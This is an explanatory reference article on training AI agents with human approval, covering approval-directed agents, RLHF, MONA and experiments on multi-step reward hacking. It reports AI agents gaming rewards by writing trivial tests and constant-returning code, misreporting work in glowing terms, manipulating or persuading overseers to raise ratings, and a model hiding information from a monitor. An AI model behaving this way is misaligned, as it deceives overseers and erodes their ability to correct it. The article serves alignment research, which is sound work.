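# Human approval as a training signal: incentives and noise in approval-based agents

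## What does it mean to train an agent on human approval?

In approval-based training, a person rates an AI system's actions, and the training process makes highly rated actions more frequent. The person judges each action by how good it seems all things considered, including its long-term effects. A more common method is to have a program or a person score the results after the system acts. Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, proposed building agents around approval in his 2014 essay *Approval directed agents*, which is available on the wiki Arbital. The proposal now has a formal definition and some experiments behind it, and a similar method is used to train chatbots. The main difficulty with approval-based training is that people misjudge actions, sometimes at random and sometimes in a consistent direction, and an agent that chooses actions by their ratings will act on those mistakes.

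### Agents, rewards and horizons

The vocabulary comes from reinforcement learning, which *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Bista, 2026) treats as a framework for making a sequence of decisions with delayed consequences and limited information. An agent is whatever makes the decisions, such as a chess program or a robot. At each step, the agent is in some state (in chess, the position on the board) and takes an action (a move). A policy is a rule that gives the action to take in each state, or the probability of taking each possible action. A reward is a number the agent receives after a step. The learning algorithm adjusts the policy, often over many trials, so that actions that lead to more reward become more likely.

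How much later reward should count towards an action is up to the designer. A chess program might receive 1 for a win and nothing before the end of the game, so judging each move by its immediate reward would teach it nothing about openings. Designers therefore usually train an agent to maximise its return, which is the sum of all rewards from now on, with later rewards shrunk by a discount factor γ between 0 and 1:

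return = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + γ³r₃ + …

The optimisation horizon is the number of future steps whose reward counts when training reinforces an action. It depends on the discount factor, γ. With γ = 0.9, a reward of 10 that arrives three steps from now adds 7.29 to the return. With γ = 1, it adds the full 10. With γ = 0, it adds nothing because only the current step counts, and researchers call this myopic training. *Framing Reinforcement Learning from Human Reward* (Knox and Stone, 2014) reports that γ rarely falls below 0.9 when a programmer writes the reward function.

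### Rating the action instead of the result

An outcome reward is a score computed from what happened after the agent acted, while approval is a human's rating of the action itself. Christiano illustrates the difference with chess in a later essay on Arbital. A person can have a preference about the move (castling looks best), its consequences (keep the bishop), or the result (win the game). Approval applies to the move and an outcome reward to the result. A sensible rater will favour castling because it seems likely to help win, so the rating reflects the rater's own forecast of the result, and the rater can give it without waiting for the game to be played out.

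Christiano describes an agent, Arthur, and a human overseer, Hugh. Arthur estimates the rating Hugh would give each available action if he considered it at length, then takes the action with the highest estimate. Christiano calls this kind of agent "approval-directed", which means the same as "approval-based". In the simplest version, Hugh has a few hours to rate how good an action is on a scale from 0 to 1, and Arthur predicts that rating for every available action.

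Arthur takes an action only if it looks good to both him and Hugh, so the quality of his decisions cannot exceed the lesser of his ability and Hugh's. In chess, he plays the moves that Hugh would think are good, which are not always good moves. Christiano argues that Arthur is still useful, even though Hugh could make the decisions himself, because Hugh mostly doesn't have to do any rating. Arthur predicts what Hugh would say after more thought than anyone could give a real decision, possibly with help from assistants and powerful computers. Hugh could also rate much smaller decisions than the final move, such as which lines of play a chess program should explore next, and a system that combines many good small decisions might play far better than Hugh does.

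Arthur's choices depend on how Hugh assigns ratings. Suppose Arthur must decide whether to drive across a bridge that he thinks has a 1% chance of collapsing, and he believes that Hugh knows for certain whether it will. If Hugh gives 1 to whichever action is actually best and 0 to everything else, driving has an expected rating of 0.99 and waiting has 0.01, so Arthur drives. Christiano suggests two fixes. Hugh can rate an action by what Arthur knew at the time, giving a high rating for crossing only when Arthur knows the bridge is safe. Or he can make the ratings reflect the stakes, with a terrible rating for driving onto a collapsing bridge and a small deduction for needless waiting. If a safe crossing scores 1, a collapse scores 0 and rightly waiting scores 1, waiting has the higher expected rating only when Hugh deducts less than about 0.01 for waiting at a safe bridge.

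Christiano's rule describes one agent choosing one action. Uesato, Kumar and colleagues (2020), in *Avoiding Tampering Incentives in Deep RL via Decoupled Approval*, turned the idea into a definition that fits standard learning algorithms. They write δ(s, a) for the human's approval of action a in state s, and require only that if the human prefers a₁ to a₂ in that state, then δ(s, a₁) > δ(s, a₂). A policy π* is approval-optimal if no other policy has higher expected approval in any state:

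π* ∈ arg max over π of E[δ(s, a)], with a drawn from π, for every state s.

In every state, the policy takes the top-rated action, or any of the top-rated actions if several tie. When the agent knows the ratings exactly, only their order matters, so multiplying every rating by ten doesn't change what it does. The sizes of the ratings matter when the agent is unsure how the human would rate an action, as Arthur was at the bridge.

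This definition does not require the ratings to be right. Uesato and colleagues separately assume that the user knows the environment well enough that maximising approval at each step also maximises the true long-run return. They leave the question of how to get such accurate approval from real people to future work. Most problems with approval-based agents arise when this assumption fails.

### Why the agent maximises approval one step at a time

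An ordinary reward covers one moment, so the learning algorithm has to add up many rewards to estimate an action's long-term consequences. An approval rating already takes into account the consequences the overseer expects. If the algorithm also adds up future ratings, it counts the same consequences repeatedly, and the result can be much worse than a little double counting.

Suppose an overseer wants a robot to walk to an exit, and gives it +1 for each step towards the exit and −0.5 for each step back. A robot that maximises only the current rating walks straight out. A robot that maximises the sum of all future ratings can do better by repeatedly stepping forward and back, because each loop nets +0.5 and leaving the room would end the ratings. With a discount factor of γ = 0.99, looping forever earns a total of about 25, while a five-step walk to the exit earns less than 5. At γ = 1, the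 total from looping grows without limit.

Real trainers' ratings have this flaw. Knox and Stone found that 45 of 46 people who had trained agents by praise and blame had given more praise than blame, including several whose agents could barely play the game. They then took models of the ratings from 19 people who had taught a simulated car to climb out of a valley, and trained new agents on each model at different discount factors (γ). All 19 models produced the worst possible performance at γ = 1, and 18 did at γ = 0.99.

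Those 19 people had been teaching a myopic agent, and they might have rated differently had they watched a far-sighted one go round in circles. So Knox and Stone ran a second experiment in which people trained a robot on a grid while it learned with a discount factor γ of 0, 0.7, 0.9, 0.99 or 1. Success still fell as γ rose, even though most trainers at the highest values gave more blame than praise. But when the researchers sent the robot back to the start after each success and let the ratings continue, agents with γ = 0.99 learned well and adapted better to changes in the environment. The drop in success came from combining mostly positive ratings with a goal that ended them.

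Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, set the two objectives side by side. The name stands for myopic optimisation with non-myopic approval.

- Ordinary reinforcement learning: choose the action a that maximises r(s, a) plus the expected discounted sum of all later rewards.
- MONA: choose the action a that maximises rᴵ(s, a) + rᴬ(s, a), where rᴵ is the immediate reward and rᴬ is the overseer's estimate of how much the action improves future prospects.

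The second objective replaces the sum over later steps with rᴬ, the overseer's rating of the action. The overseer has to give this rating without seeing what the action led to, because a rating based on observed results would reintroduce outcome reward. Removing later steps from the objective also changes what an agent can gain by influencing later ratings.

"Myopic" here describes the training, and an agent trained this way can still carry out a long plan as long as the overseer sees the point of each step as it comes. Farquhar and colleagues compare this with language models, which learn to predict one word fragment at a time but still write coherent paragraphs. However, the agent has no reason to learn a plan whose early steps make sense only to the agent. In his essay on Arbital, Christiano considers this limit the method's basic drawback, because the agent has only as much foresight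 as its user, but also part of the reason to expect the method to be robust.

### Practical relatives: TAMER, COACH and RLHF

People had trained agents on approval before anyone proposed it as a safety measure. *Interactively Shaping Agents via Human Reinforcement* (Knox and Stone, 2009) describes TAMER, a method tested on two simple games. A person watches the agent play and presses one key for good and another for bad. The program fits a model that predicts the person's rating of any action in any state, and takes the action with the highest predicted rating. It does not add up future ratings, on the grounds that an attentive trainer has already taken long-term effects into account.

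Nine people trained agents to play Tetris this way, and by the third game the agents were clearing about 66 lines on average. The nearest comparable learning program needed about 120 games to reach 50 lines. Other programs, which searched directly for good policies over thousands of games, eventually cleared hundreds of thousands of lines. Most of the trainers had stopped giving feedback by the end of the fifth game, saying they didn't think they could teach the agent to play any better. This looks a lot like Christiano's ceiling, though TAMER's simple linear model may also have limited the agents.

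*Interactive Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback* (MacGlashan, Ho and colleagues, 2017) based COACH on the finding that people's ratings of an action depend on how the agent behaved before. The researchers asked people online to train a virtual dog to reach a goal without walking on certain squares. Each person saw a dog that had behaved badly, passably or well until the last round, when every dog took the same first step. On a scale from −50 to 50, people rated that step +9.8 on average if their dog had behaved badly, −18.3 if it had behaved passably and −10.8 if it had behaved well.

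The trainers were evidently rating improvement. COACH therefore treats a rating as an estimate of the action's advantage, which is how much better the action is than what the agent would normally do in that state. A later version, in Arumugam, Lee and colleagues' *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback* (2019), uses ratings of −1, 0 or 1 directly in the learning update in place of a computed advantage. The formal definition above may not fully describe such feedback, because δ(s, a) depends only on the state and the action, while the ratings in the dog experiment also depended on the agent's history.

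Reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF, is the relative that most people have encountered, because developers use it on chatbots. Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, describes it as an important tool for deploying the latest systems. People read two answers to the same prompt and pick the better one. The developers then fit a reward model, a program that gives each answer a score r. A statistical survey with the same title as Lambert's book, *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), presents the usual way of doing so, the Bradley-Terry model, in which the probability that a person prefers answer A to answer B depends on the difference between the scores:

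P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r(A) − r(B))).

If two answers have equal scores, each has a 50% chance of being preferred, and an answer that scores 2 points higher than the other has about an 88% chance. The formula uses only the difference between scores, so the comparisons determine the ranking of answers and the gaps between them, but not where zero falls on the scale. Finally, the developers train the chatbot to produce answers that the reward model scores highly.

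Standard RLHF is a one-step problem. As Lambert explains in his book, the prompt is the state, the whole answer is a single action that receives one reward, and there is no discounting. RLHF on single answers therefore has the same structure as approval-based training. It is less clear whether the ratings amount to approval in the full sense, because a person comparing two answers may think hard about what would happen if someone followed the advice, or may just pick the answer that reads better.

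### A running example: freeing disk space

The following example is invented for this reference, and its numbers come from no experiment. A user asks an agent to free some space on a disk. The agent has four possible actions:

| Action | True value | Average rating | Noise (standard deviation) | Impact |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ASK for permission first | 2 | 2 | 0.5 | 0 |
| ARCHIVE the old files | 5 | 5 | 1 | 1 |
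| DELETE the old files | 4 | 4 | 3 | 4 |
| GLOWING REPORT: archive only a few files and describe the work in glowing terms | 1 | 7 | 1 | 1 |

True value is how good the action is for the user, all things considered. The average rating is the mean score the overseer would give if they rated the same action many times. Noise is the random scatter of single ratings around that average. DELETE has the noisiest ratings, perhaps because the overseer is unsure whether anyone will miss the files and judges differently from day to day. Impact is how much the action changes the disk and the options available afterwards. It matters only if the designer subtracts a penalty for it.

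An agent that knows the average ratings and chooses by them alone compares 2, 5, 4 and 7, and picks GLOWING REPORT. The user gets a true value of 1, the lowest in the table, when ARCHIVE would have given 5. The choice is approval-optimal in the sense that Uesato and colleagues define, but their assumption that approval is accurate fails for the report, whose average rating is 6 points too high. The ratings of ASK, ARCHIVE and DELETE are correct on average. Any excess above 4 would have put the report ahead of ARCHIVE.

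This kind of error is a bias, so averaging more ratings of the same action doesn't reduce it. A shorter horizon doesn't help either, because the agent needs only one action to get the inflated score. The overseer believes the report and sincerely gives it a 7, and no one interferes with how the rating is recorded.

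## What does approval training give an agent reason to do?

The glowing report in the disk example gets its high rating in a single step. Over several steps, an agent might also raise its ratings by changing the person who gives them. Whether training reinforces this depends on whether it uses the overseer's current judgement or the judgement they will have after the agent has acted.

### The present overseer and the future one

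Suppose the user from the disk example needs a disk cleared every week for five weeks. The agent can archive the old files each week and get a rating of 5 each time. Or it can spend the first week persuading the user that careful checking is a waste of time and that any tidy-up deserves a high score. The user is annoyed and rates that week 1, but afterwards rates the same archiving 8. These numbers are also invented, and the example leaves out the glowing report for simplicity.

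| What the agent maximises | Archive five times | Persuade once, then archive four times |
|---|---|---|
| Total of the ratings it receives | 25 | 33 |
| Total by the user's present judgement | 25 | 21 |
| This week's rating only | 5 | 1 |

Only the agent that maximises the total rating it receives has a reason to persuade the user. An agent that plans by today's user's judgement archives without persuading, because that user would give archiving a 5 whenever it happened, so a week spent on persuasion is wasted. The agent that maximises this week's rating also archives, and it doesn't need to plan.

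*AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote et al., 2024) gives a similar example. An AI system can show Bob conspiracy theories or leave him alone. Bob currently rates seeing them at −100, but seeing them makes him a believer, who then rates them at +100. Showing them for three steps gives a total of −100 + 100 + 100 = 100. If the horizon is longer than two steps, a system that maximises the total of the ratings Bob gives at each step will show them at every step.

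Letting the initial Bob judge everything removes that incentive, but it can preserve bad judgement. If Bob believes the conspiracy theories at the start, the best policy by his initial judgement is to keep showing them to him forever. Carroll and colleagues call this reward lock-in. They also describe a therapy chatbot that learns a client's preferences once, while he endorses unhealthy habits of thought, and keeps encouraging those habits even though he would later have questioned them. An approval-based agent that uses fresh ratings at every step isn't tied to the overseer's old judgement, but it has no reason to correct a misled overseer unless the overseer would approve of the correction.

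An agent that plans ahead by present standards may even have a reason to stop those standards from changing. Everitt, Hutter and colleagues (2019), in *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning*, show this with a small grid world in which an agent pushes rocks and diamonds into a goal area. The user wants diamonds. The reward function wrongly starts out rewarding rocks, but the user corrects it if the agent walks past. The agent can also change the reward function itself by stepping on certain tiles. The best behaviour depends on how the agent scores its plans:

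- An agent that maximises reward as it arrives changes the function to reward both rocks and diamonds, then collects both.
- An agent that scores the future by its current reward function, and foresees that a new function would change its later behaviour, avoids the user and keeps collecting rocks.
- An agent that scores the future by its current reward function, but plans as if it would always follow that function, doesn't bother to avoid the user. The user corrects the function and the agent collects diamonds.

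Using the present standard therefore removes the agent's reason to inflate the score, but it can give the agent a reason to protect a mistaken standard. Training on the current step alone also avoids this problem, because the agent's later behaviour doesn't affect the current action's score.

### The easy and hard problems of wireheading

Wireheading means getting reward by taking over the reward signal. The name is a reference to experiments in which rats pressed a button to stimulate the pleasure centre of their brains until they forgot to eat and sleep. In *Stable Pointers to Value II*, Demski (2018) distinguishes an "easy" problem of wireheading from a "hard" one.

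The easy problem affects any agent that maximises the reward it predicts it will receive. Such an agent has a strong reason to seize control of the reward system. The fix is to score plans with the agent's current utility function, which is its current rule for judging outcomes. A plan to rewrite that rule usually scores badly under it, because the rewrite does nothing to bring about the outcomes it scores highly. Demski calls an agent built this way an observation-utility agent.

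The hard problem is that the rule has to refer somehow to what a human wants. If the rule measures how much the human likes a plan, the agent can manipulate the human without changing the rule. Demski presents approval-based agents as a way to avoid this, since they maximise approval of individual actions and don't plan to maximise approval overall.

Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, restated the parallel in 2026. An observation-utility agent uses its current utility function to evaluate a plan to change that function, just as an approval-based agent uses the current overseer's judgment to evaluate a plan to change the overseer. A brainwashed overseer might rate the brainwashing highly, but the current overseer would generally give the plan a low score, so the agent would not carry it out.

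In practice, the current human can't judge every plan. Byrnes points out that a person going about a normal day considers several plans every second, so a useful AI system might need billions or trillions of judgements. The plans would also be expressed in terms of the AI's own model of the world, which people may be unable to read. A learned model of the overseer would have to judge the plans instead.

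A learned stand-in for human approval may be wrong, and the agent will choose the plans that the stand-in scores highest, including any it overrates. The stand-in can also fail by teaching the agent very little. In *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox*, Heath (2026) trained an agent on a learned stand-in and saw no reward hacking, but the agent behaved as intended only 11.9% of the time, compared with 99.9% with exact approval. Heath's training runs were very short, so more training might close some of that gap.

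The model standing in for the overseer may also be unable to assess the plan. If an AI is inventing a new kind of nanotechnology, a model of the overseer's judgement will reflect no more knowledge of the subject than the overseer has. An agent that seeks the overseer's later approval can build the device and show that it works, but an agent that needs approval for the idea has to convince someone who can't understand it. Demski had raised a version of this problem in 2018, asking how approval-based agents could compete with systems that plan ahead.

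### Reading incentives off a diagram

A causal influence diagram can make precise the claim that an agent has "no reason" to change the future overseer. *Agent Incentives* (Everitt, Carey and colleagues, 2021) uses these diagrams to work out which parts of the world an agent could gain by controlling. A diagram contains the agent's decision, the utility it maximises, and any other variables that matter. An arrow from one variable to another means the first can directly affect the second. Arrows into the decision show what the agent knows when it decides.

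One of their examples is a system that chooses posts for a user and maximises clicks. The posts affect clicks in two ways:

posts → clicks

posts → user's opinions → clicks

The designers want the system to find posts the user likes, not to make the user's opinions more extreme so that clicks are easier to get. The question is whether the system has an instrumental control incentive on the user's opinions, which is Everitt and colleagues' term for being able to get clicks by influencing those opinions.

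To define this for any variable X, imagine that the agent could choose how its decision affects X while all the decision's other effects stayed the same. If that choice would make a difference to expected utility, the agent has an incentive to control X. Formally, the incentive exists in a given situation if, for every optimal policy,

E[U with X set as decision d would set it] ≠ E[U],

where U is the agent's utility, d is an alternative decision, and both expectations take into account what the agent has observed.

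Everitt and colleagues prove that a diagram allows an incentive to control X if and only if a path of arrows leads from the decision to the utility through X. If there is no such path, either the decision can't affect X or X can't affect the utility, so changing the decision's effect on X leaves the utility unchanged. For any diagram that has such a path, they show how to fill in the details so that the incentive exists.

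The posts a system shows can change the user's opinions, which affect what the user clicks, so a system rewarded for clicks may have an incentive to change those opinions. Everitt and colleagues suggest rewarding it instead for the clicks predicted by a separate model of the user's original tastes. The posts still change the user's opinions, but the opinions no longer affect the reward. This resembles having the present overseer judge a plan, and it depends on a similar condition, which is that the model must predict what the original user would click without including the effect of earlier posts.

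The path test can rule out an incentive, but a path alone doesn't establish one, because the variables along it might have no effect in practice. The test also doesn't measure how strong an incentive is or account for side effects. For example, the redesigned system might still make users' opinions more extreme because the posts with the most predicted clicks happen to have that effect.

### What short-horizon training removes

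Farquhar and colleagues use the path test to compare ordinary reinforcement learning with MONA, their method that trains only on the current step's reward and the overseer's approval. In their diagram, the agent's action aᵢ affects the state sᵢ, which affects the next state, and so on to the end of the task:

aᵢ → sᵢ → sᵢ₊₁ → … → s_T

Each state also has an arrow to that step's reward. According to Theorem 3.1, ordinary reinforcement learning gives the agent an incentive to control all of these states and rewards, while MONA gives it an incentive to control only the current state, reward and approval.

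The proof traces the arrows from the agent's action to its utility, which in ordinary reinforcement learning includes every reward from now on. For any later state, a path leads from the action, through the states in between, to that state and then to its reward. Since the state and its reward are both on a path from the action to the utility, the agent may gain by controlling them.

In MONA, the utility for action aᵢ has only two parts, the immediate reward rᵢᴵ and the approval rᵢᴬ. The relevant paths are short:

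aᵢ → sᵢ → rᵢᴵ

aᵢ → sᵢ → rᵢᴬ

The action still affects every later state, but no arrow leads from a later state to the current reward or approval, and later rewards don't count towards this action's utility. No later state or reward is on a path from the decision to the utility, so the agent has no incentive to control any of them. In the five-week example, persuading the user still raises the later ratings, but those ratings don't reinforce the persuasion.

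The result holds only if the overseer rates the action before seeing what it led to. Otherwise the diagram would need an arrow from sᵢ₊₁ to rᵢᴬ. That arrow would create a path from the action through the next state to the utility, and the agent could gain by making that state look good.

Even without that arrow, the agent has an incentive to control the current approval. Farquhar and colleagues note that it can still gain by making a human rater think an action will have good results, as the glowing report does. Tampering with the recorded rating also controls the current approval, but it needs a different remedy.

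The theorem describes what the training objective rewards, but a trained model may not behave accordingly. For example, goals or habits from earlier training might lead it to keep pursuing a reward hack that MONA gives it no reason to learn. Farquhar and colleagues make this point about models whose developers have given them a "character".

An agent can also find a multi-step reward hack by accident. If the steps that set up the hack happen to earn a high rating by themselves, short-horizon training will reinforce them, and the agent may then be close enough to find the remaining steps. Farquhar and colleagues think this is much less dangerous than training that actively searches for such hacks, and very unlikely in the real world, but they don't prove either claim.

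Even the claim that a shorter horizon leads to less long-term reward is hard to prove. Farquhar and colleagues give a small decision problem in which an agent that looks one step ahead earns a total reward of 91, while an agent that looks two steps ahead earns −91. The one-step agent does better because the option that looks best immediately happens to be the best in the long run. Carroll and colleagues add that shortening the horizon can create new incentives to influence people. For example, flattery that pleases the user today might become the best choice because the harm it does next month no longer counts in training.

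### Can the overseer be fooled in imagination?

Richard Ngo, an AI researcher, argued in 2020 that short-horizon training has no clear safety advantage. Part of his argument is mathematical. Let M(s, a) be the approval for action a in state s. An agent that maximises M one step at a time makes the same choices as a far-sighted agent with the reward

R(s, a, s′) = M(s, a) − γ max M(s′, a′),

where s′ is the next state and the maximum is over the actions a′ available there. Suppose an action has an approval of 5, the best action in the next state has an approval of 7, and γ is 0.9. The reward for the first action is 5 − 6.3 = −1.3. The far-sighted agent adds the discounted value of the next state, 6.3, and gets back to 5. Since this works for any set of ratings, a short horizon can't make bad ratings safe. If the overseer approves of actions that lead to a bad outcome, both agents will take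 them.

The equivalence assumes that the agent can't influence the training process. If it can raise its later ratings, the two kinds of training create different incentives, because only the far-sighted agent gains by seeking those ratings. Theorem 3.1 describes this difference. Ngo accepts the difference but doubts it will help much when the agent influences training by manipulating a human, because a human who rates an action has to imagine the future.

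He illustrates this with an agent that writes a novel one paragraph at a time. The agent plans a book containing pro-AI propaganda. The overseer reads the first paragraph and, to judge how promising it is, predicts how the book will continue. If the imagined propaganda persuades the overseer, or just seems likely to sell, the first paragraph gets a higher rating. Training on the current rating alone then reinforces the long-term plan.

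An overseer who can't predict the later paragraphs in that much detail couldn't be manipulated this way, but Ngo thinks such an overseer also couldn't train an agent to do difficult work. To approve of making a particular bolt for a rocket, an overseer needs to foresee months in advance that the rocket will need it. Ngo expects engineering plans to depend on exact details more than persuasion does, so an overseer with enough foresight to supervise building the rocket would probably also have enough to be manipulated.

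In the interview *David Lindner on Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval* (2025), Daniel Filan put this objection to Lindner, who worked on MONA. Lindner agreed that a policy like the novelist's could be optimal under short-horizon training, but replied that training is unlikely to find it, because training changes a model a little at a time and each change has to improve the current rating. In Lindner's view, Ngo starts with a model that already makes long-term plans against its overseers, and doesn't explain how training would produce one. The early steps of a long reward hack will usually look strange to a human, who will tend to rate them below an ordinary step even without noticing the hack.

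Filan answered with a case in which small changes are enough. An AI designs chemicals and happens to make one that is slightly toxic to the brain and makes people feel good. The overseer imagines taking it, foresees feeling woozy and giving a thumbs up, and so gives a thumbs up now. Training then favours slightly more toxic chemicals, and the process repeats. Lindner had no argument against this story given its assumptions. He said that the overseer was letting a future reward influence the present rating, and that one of the main choices in designing approval is how much it depends on predicted outcomes. He also suggested that a prediction might make the overseer more careful, since someone who watches a simulation of themselves taking the drug and then praising it may well be more suspicious than someone who has already taken it.

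Filan and Lindner agreed that the danger arises when an overseer can predict that an action will lead to high ratings later, but can't predict the bad means by which it will do so. An overseer who doesn't foresee the high ratings has no reason to reward the action for them, and one who foresees both the ratings and the bad means will disapprove. Lindner thought the dangerous case would be rare when a person imagines the steps one by one, though he accepted that it could happen if the ratings came from a prediction market, where people bet on results.

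Filan thought the problem could also arise when an AI delegates. Suppose an AI proposes to set up a company, or another program, to pursue some target. The overseer may be confident that the company or program will hit the target without knowing how. A rule against creating such things would be hard to apply, since even asking a friend for help is a little like setting up something to pursue a goal. Lindner replied that the overseer in this example is again approving of an outcome in advance, and said he had no general method for designing approval that avoids the problem.

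Lindner's reply works well when the overseer approves of a step because they understand how it will help. The reply gets weaker as the overseer relies more on forecasts of results. Ngo's rocket example suggests that overseers will rely on forecasts most in difficult tasks, where they can no longer follow every step and may have little else to base their approval on.

### Approving the agent's reasoning

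Even when training counts only the current rating, the agent can gain by exploiting mistakes in that rating. In the disk example, an agent might consider thousands of ways to word its report and pick the one with the highest predicted rating. The more wordings it considers, the more likely it is to find one that makes poor work look excellent.

In a 2014 essay, Christiano proposes using approval to choose the agent's internal steps as well as its actions. Arthur would then carry out a calculation because Hugh would rate that calculation highly, rather than because it helps him find a highly rated action. Hugh would presumably disapprove of Arthur searching for wording that hides poor work, so Arthur wouldn't search for it. Hugh's ratings of finished reports would be as unreliable as before, but Arthur wouldn't be looking for ways to exploit them.

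Arthur can't choose every operation by asking whether Hugh would approve of it. A computer moves a number from one place in memory to another because that is the next instruction in the program. Working out whether Hugh would approve of the move would involve moving more numbers, so Arthur would never get started. At some level, Arthur has to follow fixed instructions or simple learned rules. Christiano says that goal-directed agents have the same limitation, since they don't consult their goals before every operation either.

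The larger problem is that nobody knows how to train an agent to reason in this way. Standard training scores the output and adjusts the model's weights to raise the score. That reinforces any internal process that leads to high scores, including a search for the overseer's mistakes. To reinforce only approved reasoning, developers would need to see the model's internal steps, get meaningful ratings of them, and use those ratings to change the model.

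Rating a language model's written reasoning may not be enough, because the text can conceal part of what the model is doing. In one of Farquhar and colleagues' experiments, a model trained with ordinary reinforcement learning learned to hide a loan applicant's nationality in its notes, where a monitor would miss it.

Christiano later suggested that building an agent from separate modules might help, because the overseer could then apply extra requirements to the module that makes strategic decisions. But he also said it was unclear how to predict what a system would do from an overseer's approval of each of its parts.

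Byrnes thinks human pride may work somewhat like an approval-based agent. Suppose Alex admires someone who values honesty. Alex wants this person's praise and could perhaps get it by lying. But considering the lie makes Alex feel bad, because Alex imagines what the person would think of it now. The imagined disapproval affects the plan while Alex is still forming it. Byrnes takes this as evidence that an intelligent mind can work this way, but doesn't know whether it will lead to a method for building safe AI.

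## Does short-horizon approval training prevent reward hacking in experiments?

Theorem 3.1 shows that MONA gives an agent no reason to prepare for later rewards, but it doesn't show what a real model will learn. Farquhar and colleagues at Google DeepMind compared MONA with ordinary reinforcement learning on two language-model tasks and a small grid world. In all three, ordinary training led to reward hacking (the agent scored highly through behaviour its designers wouldn't want), but MONA training did not.

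These hacks were multi-step, meaning they needed at least two steps working together to earn the high score. MONA isn't meant to prevent single-step hacks such as the glowing report in the disk example.

### How the two methods assign credit

Ordinary reinforcement learning and MONA both let the agent attempt a task and then score each step. In a two-step task, ordinary reinforcement learning credits the first action with both scores, while MONA credits it with only the first. To train a neural network with MONA, Farquhar and colleagues split each recorded attempt into single steps and run a standard learning algorithm on them as if each were a complete task.

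The grid world used separate numbers for the immediate reward and the overseer's approval, while the language-model tasks used one score for both because the first step mattered only for its effect on the second. In the main experiments, both methods received the same scores and differed only in whether later scores were passed back to earlier actions.

RLHF on single chatbot answers is already close to MONA, as Lindner told Filan. The two methods differ when an agent works through a long task. A developer could let the agent work for a day, score the final result, and apply that score to everything the agent did. With MONA, in Lindner's example, the developer might let it work for an hour and then rate whether its approach to the problem is good. MONA can also combine the overseer's approval with a reward from the environment, such as whether a program runs.

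### Writing tests and then code

The first task simulates a developer who can't check a program directly and relies on the AI to help define what counts as correct. The agent, Google's language model Gemini 1.5 Flash, read a programming problem in plain English and wrote ten tests, each giving an input and the output a correct program should produce. It then saw the problem and its own tests, and wrote the program.

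- **Score for the tests:** A separate copy of Gemini 1.5 Flash, which stayed fixed throughout training, judged each test. Its instructions were to give 1 if the input was valid and the expected output correct, 0.3 if only one of these held, and 0 if neither did, and then to average the results. They gave no credit for covering the difficult cases.
- **Score for the program:** The program earned the fraction of the agent's own tests that it passed, minus 0.002 for each character of code.

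The test score counted for a tenth as much as the program score. Errors such as writing the wrong number of tests also carried small penalties. To find out whether the programs really worked, the researchers ran them on trusted tests not used in training.

The dataset had 649 problems for training and 500 for evaluation. Gemini was already good at problems like these, so Farquhar and colleagues told it in the prompts that it was a "bad programmer" who should write an incorrect solution. This left room for improvement during training, but they think it also subtly affected what the model tried and learned.

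Over ten training runs of each method with different random seeds, ordinary training reached a higher measured score than MONA, but its programs did worse on the trusted tests. MONA's lower measured score is expected, because only ordinary training maximises the total score.

An invented example shows why the methods diverge. Suppose thorough tests score 0.9 and the agent's program passes 60% of them, while trivial tests score 0.8 and the program passes them all. Ignoring the penalties and discounting, the credit for writing the tests is:

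| Tests written | Weighted test score | Program score | Credit under ordinary training | Credit under MONA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thorough | 0.09 | 0.60 | 0.69 | 0.09 |
| Trivial | 0.08 | 1.00 | 1.08 | 0.08 |

Ordinary training reinforces the trivial tests because they make the next step easier. MONA reinforces the thorough ones, by a small margin.

The agents' tests began to differ before the hacking was clear from the scores. After 300 to 400 training steps, both agents were making fewer obvious mistakes. In one problem, the task was to write a program that capitalises the first and last letters of every word in a string. The ordinarily trained agent tested it only on single words and an empty string, while the MONA agent also tried sentences, single letters and a lone space.

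By about 500 steps, the agent from ordinary training was typically writing the same trivial test ten times. For a problem about sorting a list, it tested only the list 1, 2, 3, 4, 5, which is already in order, and wrote a program that returned its input unchanged. The MONA agent called Python's sorting function. Returning the input takes eight fewer characters than sorting it, so the length penalty gave the hack a small further advantage. Later in training, the agent from ordinary training settled on programs that returned a constant.

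Farquhar and colleagues confirmed that both agents tried multi-step hacks during training. The MONA agent therefore had the chance to learn them, but it got no credit for writing easy tests when its program later passed them.

Even if the agent writes good tests, it can hack the second step by writing a program that recognises each test input and returns the expected answer without solving the problem. This takes only one action, so MONA doesn't remove the incentive for it. Lindner said this sometimes happened, more often under ordinary training than under MONA, though he couldn't explain the difference. The length penalty limited it. If each special case takes 40 characters, ten of them reduce the reward by 0.8 points, while passing every test adds only 1.

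Lindner argues that single-step hacks are easier to catch and fix because the agent has fewer ways to mislead its overseer in one step than in ten. Over many steps, it can also reach situations that people don't understand, where they have little to rely on except the score. The length penalty fits this argument, since the hack was visible in a single piece of code. It also shows that the argument depends on someone noticing the hack and being able to change the score to discourage it.

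### How much depended on the rater

Filan asked why the MONA agent didn't write trivial tests anyway. The rater's instructions cover only validity and correctness, so ten copies of an easy, correct test should get full marks. Under MONA, the agent gets no extra credit for making the next step easy, but a rater that followed these instructions wouldn't reward thoroughness either. Trivial tests are also the shortest and simplest to write.

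Lindner expected that if trivial and thorough tests scored the same, the agent would keep its initial habit of writing reasonable tests, because training wouldn't push it towards either. But he thought the main reason it wrote reasonable tests was probably that the rater didn't follow its instructions exactly and gave somewhat higher scores to more comprehensive tests. The team hadn't run a version that rewarded correctness alone.

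The scoring instructions make Filan's objection stronger, because thorough tests are harder to get right. Ten copies of an easy, correct test score 1, while ten varied tests score (9 + 0.3) / 10 = 0.93 if one has a wrong expected output. A rater that followed the instructions exactly would therefore slightly favour easy tests, and MONA would reinforce that preference. The MONA agent did make such an error in the capitalisation problem, where it gave the wrong expected output for one of its sentences.

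Filan's wider concern was that preparing for a hack might look as good to a human overseer as honest work. Safety would then depend on which strategies a model happened to try first. Lindner replied that both methods used the same rater, yet only ordinary training led to multi-step hacking. He also thought the rater was a fair model of a human overseer, who may not be able to explain everything that makes a set of tests useful but would find ten copies of one test odd. As in his reply to Ngo, he expects the first step of a hack to look a little worse than an honest step in most cases. A small difference in the average rating is enough for training to favour the honest step.

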